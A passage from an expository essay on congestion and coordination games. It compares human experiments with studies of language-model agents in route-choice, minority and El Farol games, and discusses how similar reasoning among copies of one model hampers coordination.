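Economists have found similar patterns in *market-entry games*, in which each player decides whether to enter a market. The payoff from entering falls as more players enter, while staying out usually pays a fixed amount. The number of entrants tends to approach equilibrium so quickly that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman compared it to magic in 1988. As in the route-choice games, individual behaviour is much less orderly. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998) reports large differences between individuals that did not diminish with practice.

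Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, show that learning theory predicts *sorting* in these games, meaning that in the long run some players always enter and the others always stay out. They thought earlier experiments might have been too short to show this, so they ran more rounds. With minimal information, participants began to approach equilibrium only after nearly 100 rounds. When participants could see what each of the others had chosen, they coordinated on a pure equilibrium after many rounds. Kets singles this out as an exception among experiments on congestion games.

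In the route-choice experiments, even full feedback covered only the number of people on each route, so a participant who always took the main road had no way of letting the others know. Once players can see who does what, they can recognize a fixed assignment of people to routes and plan around it. Kets reports a related result from the minority game, where players switched less often if they could see each other's individual choices.

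But Kets points out that market entry gives players a special reason to commit. A player known to enter every time discourages others from entering and so protects their profit. In the minority game, a player who commits to one side gains no such protection, because the last player to choose can still decide which side is the minority. In the 18-driver game, a driver who became known for always taking the main road would help the others plan but would earn no more than they did in equilibrium. It is therefore uncertain whether 18 drivers who could see each other's choices would sort themselves as the market entrants did.

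### What the evidence means for the competing views

These experiments are most encouraging for people who care only about the number of cars on each road. Average loads came close to equilibrium in Bonn, Arizona and Tianjin, with two routes and with eight, although the participants never agreed on who should go where. The average can still be a poor forecast for a given morning, because a couple of misplaced cars matter in groups of 16 or 18. Costs in the eight-route network also stayed more than a tenth above equilibrium. Traffic did not settle as Wardrop expected, because people kept switching routes even while the load stayed near equilibrium.

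The shared lottery describes people's behavior poorly. It implies that everyone changes roads equally often on average, but some participants never changed and others changed almost every time. A defender could reply that the lottery was meant for perfectly rational players who choose once, while these participants were not perfectly rational and chose repeatedly. On that defense, the theory can stand as an ideal, but average loads near equilibrium cannot count as evidence for it. The average loads in the pure and mixed equilibria also differ by less than a third of a car on each road in the 18-driver game.

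The experiments gave participants no public labels, so they do not test whether drivers with numbers could agree on a rule. But participants could use the previous round as a precedent. After a round with a 12/6 split, "take the road you took last time" is a rule that everyone can follow, and it sends different people to different roads and keeps the group in equilibrium. It resembles Schelling's game with the marked and blank sheets, in which most players left their sheet as it was. Participants in the route-choice experiments often switched roads, perhaps because they could not tell whether the others would stay. The market-entry result suggests that a precedent works better when people can see who followed it.

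Differences between players clearly matter, but not quite as the theory of private tastes suggests. A driver whose lasting preference for one road outweighed the traffic would stick to that road, and few participants did. Harsanyi's tastes fluctuate from one occasion to the next, so they are easier to reconcile with constant switching. The differences the experimenters found were mostly in how people reacted to recent traffic. These differences help keep the load steady, but they do not determine who takes which road. They may develop through repeated play rather than exist beforehand, since identical learners developed such differences in the simulation.

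The evidence is harder to interpret for the view that common knowledge of rationality leaves every choice open. Any choice is rationalizable in the two-road games, so no pattern of road choices could contradict that view. The view also doesn't explain why average loads are so close to equilibrium. The models that do explain this, such as those of Selten and colleagues and Mak and colleagues, assume very little reasoning about other people. Their players respond to what a road cost them before and need not know whether anybody else is rational.

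## Whether players who reason alike coordinate better or worse

Drivers in the Bonn experiment reacted to slow trips in opposite ways, which helped keep the load steady. Ideally rational drivers might lack such differences. If they have the same information and reason in the same way, they may all make the same forecast. In a congestion game, a shared forecast tends to be wrong, because drivers who all expect one road to be clear will all take it and congest it. Researchers can now test this by having many copies of one language model choose between the same two roads.

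### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar modeled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. The 100 people don't talk to each other beforehand and know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 to come and stays home if they expect more.

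All 100 people turn up if everybody expects a quiet evening, and nobody does if everybody expects a crowd. Arthur concluded that there is "no deductively rational solution", because many ways of forecasting from past attendance are defensible and a person who doesn't know which ones the others use has no correct way to choose their own.

The 18 drivers have the same difficulty. If they all expect at most 11 others on the main road, all 18 take it and need 42 minutes, and if they all expect 12 or more, they all take the side road and need 66. Any whole number they all expect is therefore wrong. The only forecast that can be correct is an average of 11.6, the one behind the shared lottery, and it is correct only if the indifferent drivers happen to choose in the right proportions.

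Arthur simulated on a computer how imperfect reasoners would cope. He gave each of 100 people a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had them follow whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. On average, 40 percent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing.

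Arthur left his readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. With the same rules and the same attendance record, all 100 people would follow the same forecast every week, so the bar would be either full or empty. His result therefore depends on people reasoning differently.

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into the minority game in 1997, according to the Santa Fe Institute's page *The El Farol Bar Problem*. In the minority game, too, if all the players act on the same prediction, they all lose.

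### What likeness costs

Suppose two players each pick one of several options and win only if their picks differ. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that if both apply the same deterministic rule to the same information, they always lose. They would always win if the game rewarded matching instead. In the first game, choosing at random guarantees each player an even chance of winning when there are two options, and a better chance when there are more.

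Larger groups pay for partial likeness too. In the identical-roads game, suppose each of N drivers is equally likely to take either road, and let ρ be the correlation between any two drivers' choices. It is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same road. The average trip then takes

60 + 40/N + 40ρ(1 − 1/N) minutes.

The term 40/N, the extra travel time from independent coin tosses, shrinks toward zero as the group grows, but the extra time from correlation does not. At ρ = 0.1, the average trip takes 64.7 minutes with 50 drivers and still takes 64 with a million. This is why Kalai's theorem about large games requires players' types to be independent.

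### Fifty copies of one model

Ezaki and colleagues had 50 agents choose between the two identical roads for 60 rounds. Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning mode off. It received the rules, its own road choices and travel times from the last five days, and one of four traffic broadcasts. The researchers also asked every agent to consider how the other drivers might react. They ran each version ten times.

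| Broadcast | Average trip (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all changed roads every morning |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | Swung between the roads, less and less widely |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | About 96 percent stayed on the other road |

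If the agents had chosen roads by coin toss, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes. Without a broadcast, they reacted to their own slow trips so uniformly that the crowd moved from one road to the other and back. With the warning, most agents avoided the recommended road, apparently because they expected others to take it. In a typical 47/3 split, each of the 47 needed about 95 minutes and could have saved 69 by being the only one to switch. Ezaki and colleagues extended these ten runs to 100 rounds, and no group broke out of this pattern.

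The warning did less harm when only some agents received it. When 12 of the 50 received the tip with the warning and the other 38 received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took about 64 minutes. All the agents still ran on the same model, but the two groups had different information and tended to make opposite choices.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes under either broadcast, while groups of 20 agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. Choosing roads by coin toss would also have given 62 minutes, so the people had not found a way to assign themselves to roads. They avoided crowding because their habits differed. Some usually followed the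 tip and others usually did the opposite, and these habits were fairly stable. With the warning, 11 of 120 people took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

Another 240 people played in mixed groups of 20, and every group saw the tip with the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents / people | Average trip for agents | Average trip for people | Average for the group |
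|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 15 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 / 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 / 5 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |

The more agents there were, the more often people took the road that the agents avoided. If 15 agents all take one road, the five people do best by taking the other, and the trip then takes the agents 80 minutes and the people 40. The groups came close to this. The people could adapt to the agents because the agents were predictable, although at the end most people misjudged how many agents there were.

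### Other models and more reasoning

The warning had a smaller effect on agents from other companies, but this does not mean they coordinated better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash already had long trips with the tip alone, so the warning had less room to lengthen them. The averages below come from five runs of each version.

| Model | Reasoning requested | Tip alone (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) |
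|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Medium | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini a great deal when there was a warning, although medium effort did worse than low. It hurt GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, whose agents crowded onto one road even without a warning. In one run with the tip alone, 88 percent of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Stated reasons may not reveal how a model decides, but these suggest that Luna inferred the warning on its own, and thinking one step further about other drivers doesn't help if they all do the same.

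### Minority games and crowded bars

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play a repeated minority game in which winners gained a point and losers lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents, but that could easily be chance. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points less than the five Flash-Lite agents.

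Pro, the stronger model, did worse than Flash-Lite when all 11 agents ran on the same model. The Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 points a round, and the Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. Agents choosing by coin toss would lose about 0.25, and agents in a pure equilibrium, with five winners and six losers, would lose only 0.09. Any six of the 11 agents form a losing majority when they make the same choice, so a shared habit is enough to explain the Pro agents' losses, however good or bad their reasoning. The experiment was small, with one to three runs of each version.

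*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that larger models did worse in a version of Arthur's problem too. In groups of four agents with room for two, too many agents went in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models and 53.8 percent with smaller ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the figure would be 31.25 percent. The comparison between model sizes is uncertain because the 43 runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the experimenters gave the agents.

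Coin tosses are also a questionable standard for judging these agents, because the experimenters told them to maximize their own points. An agent scored by going when there was room or by staying away when there wasn't. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent goes with a probability of about 0.65, and too many go 57 percent of the time. Three agents going is even a pure equilibrium, because any one of them who stayed away instead would still lose. Frequent overcrowding is bad for the group, but it doesn't prove that the agents chose badly for themselves.

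Agents can overcrowd a resource even when their choices are not strongly correlated. In Mori and Johnson's groups of three agents sharing a resource with room for one, agents with an optimistic personality overcrowded it in 89 percent of rounds because they chose it too often, although their choices were almost uncorrelated.

Identical agents can also come to behave differently. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move, talk to others nearby and keep short memories. In ten runs, the number in the bar settled slightly above 12, the level at which it became crowded. Agents that had been in the bar longer were more likely to stay when it filled up. All the agents started with the same model and no memories, but they started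 in different positions and soon had different experiences. The 18 drivers choose once, without talking, so they have no chance to diverge in this way.

### Matching and differing without any history

Experiments in which players choose only once come closer to the drivers' situation. Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models and 301 people twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, others won if they matched another player's answer, and the rest won if they gave a different one. The table shows the share of pairs whose answers matched. Each model was paired with a copy of itself.

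| Reward | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

The models were much better than people at matching each other's choices but much worse at choosing differently. They often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but copies of the same model still often chose the same thing. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference. Copies differed more often when Ballestero and colleagues had them write a long list of answers and choose one at random.

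When there are only two roads, neither is an obscure choice. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports experiments in which copies of one model had to choose different targets. Without randomness, they failed in every episode, even when one was publicly the leader and the other the follower. An agent that predicts a copy of itself only repeats its own reasoning, so it learns nothing that would distinguish the two.

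But some models can choose differently from their copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and scored outcomes from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, several smaller models scored below −0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did far better, with the latter scoring at least 0.86. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie. However, they queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2 and showed them a payoff table, so a copy that knew its position could have used it as an index.

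### Similarity and rationality

The agents in these experiments were similar, but they were not ideally rational. Staying on the crowded road can be rational on any one morning, if a driver expects most of the others to follow the tip and switch. But the agents of Ezaki and colleagues kept staying after dozens of trips of about 95 minutes, even though the broadcast kept reporting that the other road was less crowded. A rational driver would have stopped expecting the others to switch. The crowding was not an equilibrium, so it can't show what mutual knowledge of rationality leads to.

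Common knowledge of rationality does not imply that players reason alike, since they can still hold different conjectures. Copies of a model share more than rationality, including habits and judgments about what is obvious. The experiments show that this similarity can prevent coordination when players need to differ, even if each player thinks about the others, but they do not show what perfectly rational players would do.

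### Could like reasoners share a lottery or a label?

Exact copies who know they are copies might coordinate better if each treats its own decision as a decision for all of them and asks which common strategy would be best. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea with players who assume that if they change strategy, each of the others will make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 they play an ordinary symmetric Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 they play whichever common strategy is best for the group.

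In the 18-driver game, this reasoning leads every driver to take the main road with probability (58 + 51b)/(85 + 85b). The probability falls from 0.682 for unrelated drivers (b = 0) to 0.641 for exact copies (b = 1), which minimizes the average trip time when all drivers use the same lottery. Copies would therefore avoid all choosing the same road, but they would save only about nine seconds compared with the shared equilibrium lottery and would still miss the 12/6 split on most mornings.

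Exact copies would gain much more in the Braess network with the free link, where the through route is dominant and costs each driver 360. They would take it with a probability of only about 0.18 and otherwise choose evenly between the two outer routes, for an average cost of about 302. But this requires each driver to treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. That reasoning is invalid in standard game theory because a driver who switches doesn't cause anyone else to switch. Language models also differ in how they respond to similarity. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When told that the other player was 100 percent similar, six of the models always cooperated, while GPT-5.4 mini always defected.

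A shared lottery works only if each player has a private source of chance. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that agents with the same decision rule and equivalent information can act differently only if something inside them differs. Chong and colleagues tried to create such a difference by giving every agent a private random number each round. The Pro agents' choices became less correlated in two of the three group sizes where they could measure this, but the agents did no better against the smaller model. The agents mostly ignored the number: only 58 percent of their choices fitted the obvious rule of choosing side A when the number was below one half, compared with 50 percent by chance.

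Numbering the drivers would help more, although they would still have to agree on a rule for using the numbers. Exact copies with the same list would all choose the same rule, so their likeness would now help them. If they could each speak once, they could even number themselves. Each driver would toss a coin 20 times and announce the results as a number, and the chance that at least two drivers would get the same number would be about 1 in 6,900.

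Agents do not always use the labels they have. Ezaki and colleagues told each agent its number among 50 commuters, so a rule that sent odd and even numbers to different roads would have produced an equilibrium. The lopsided traffic shows that the agents did not settle on such a rule.

A rule can also appear to distinguish between players when it doesn't. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a plan by Claude Opus 4.5 for a game in which two players try to choose the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers numbered differently. Under the plan, both start with the lever they see as number 1. After that, a player moves to the other's lever if they see it as a higher number than their own, and otherwise stays. If their first levers differ, each sees the other's as higher than 1, so both move and trade places, although the model predicted that exactly one would move.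 Each then sees the other on lever 1, so neither moves again.
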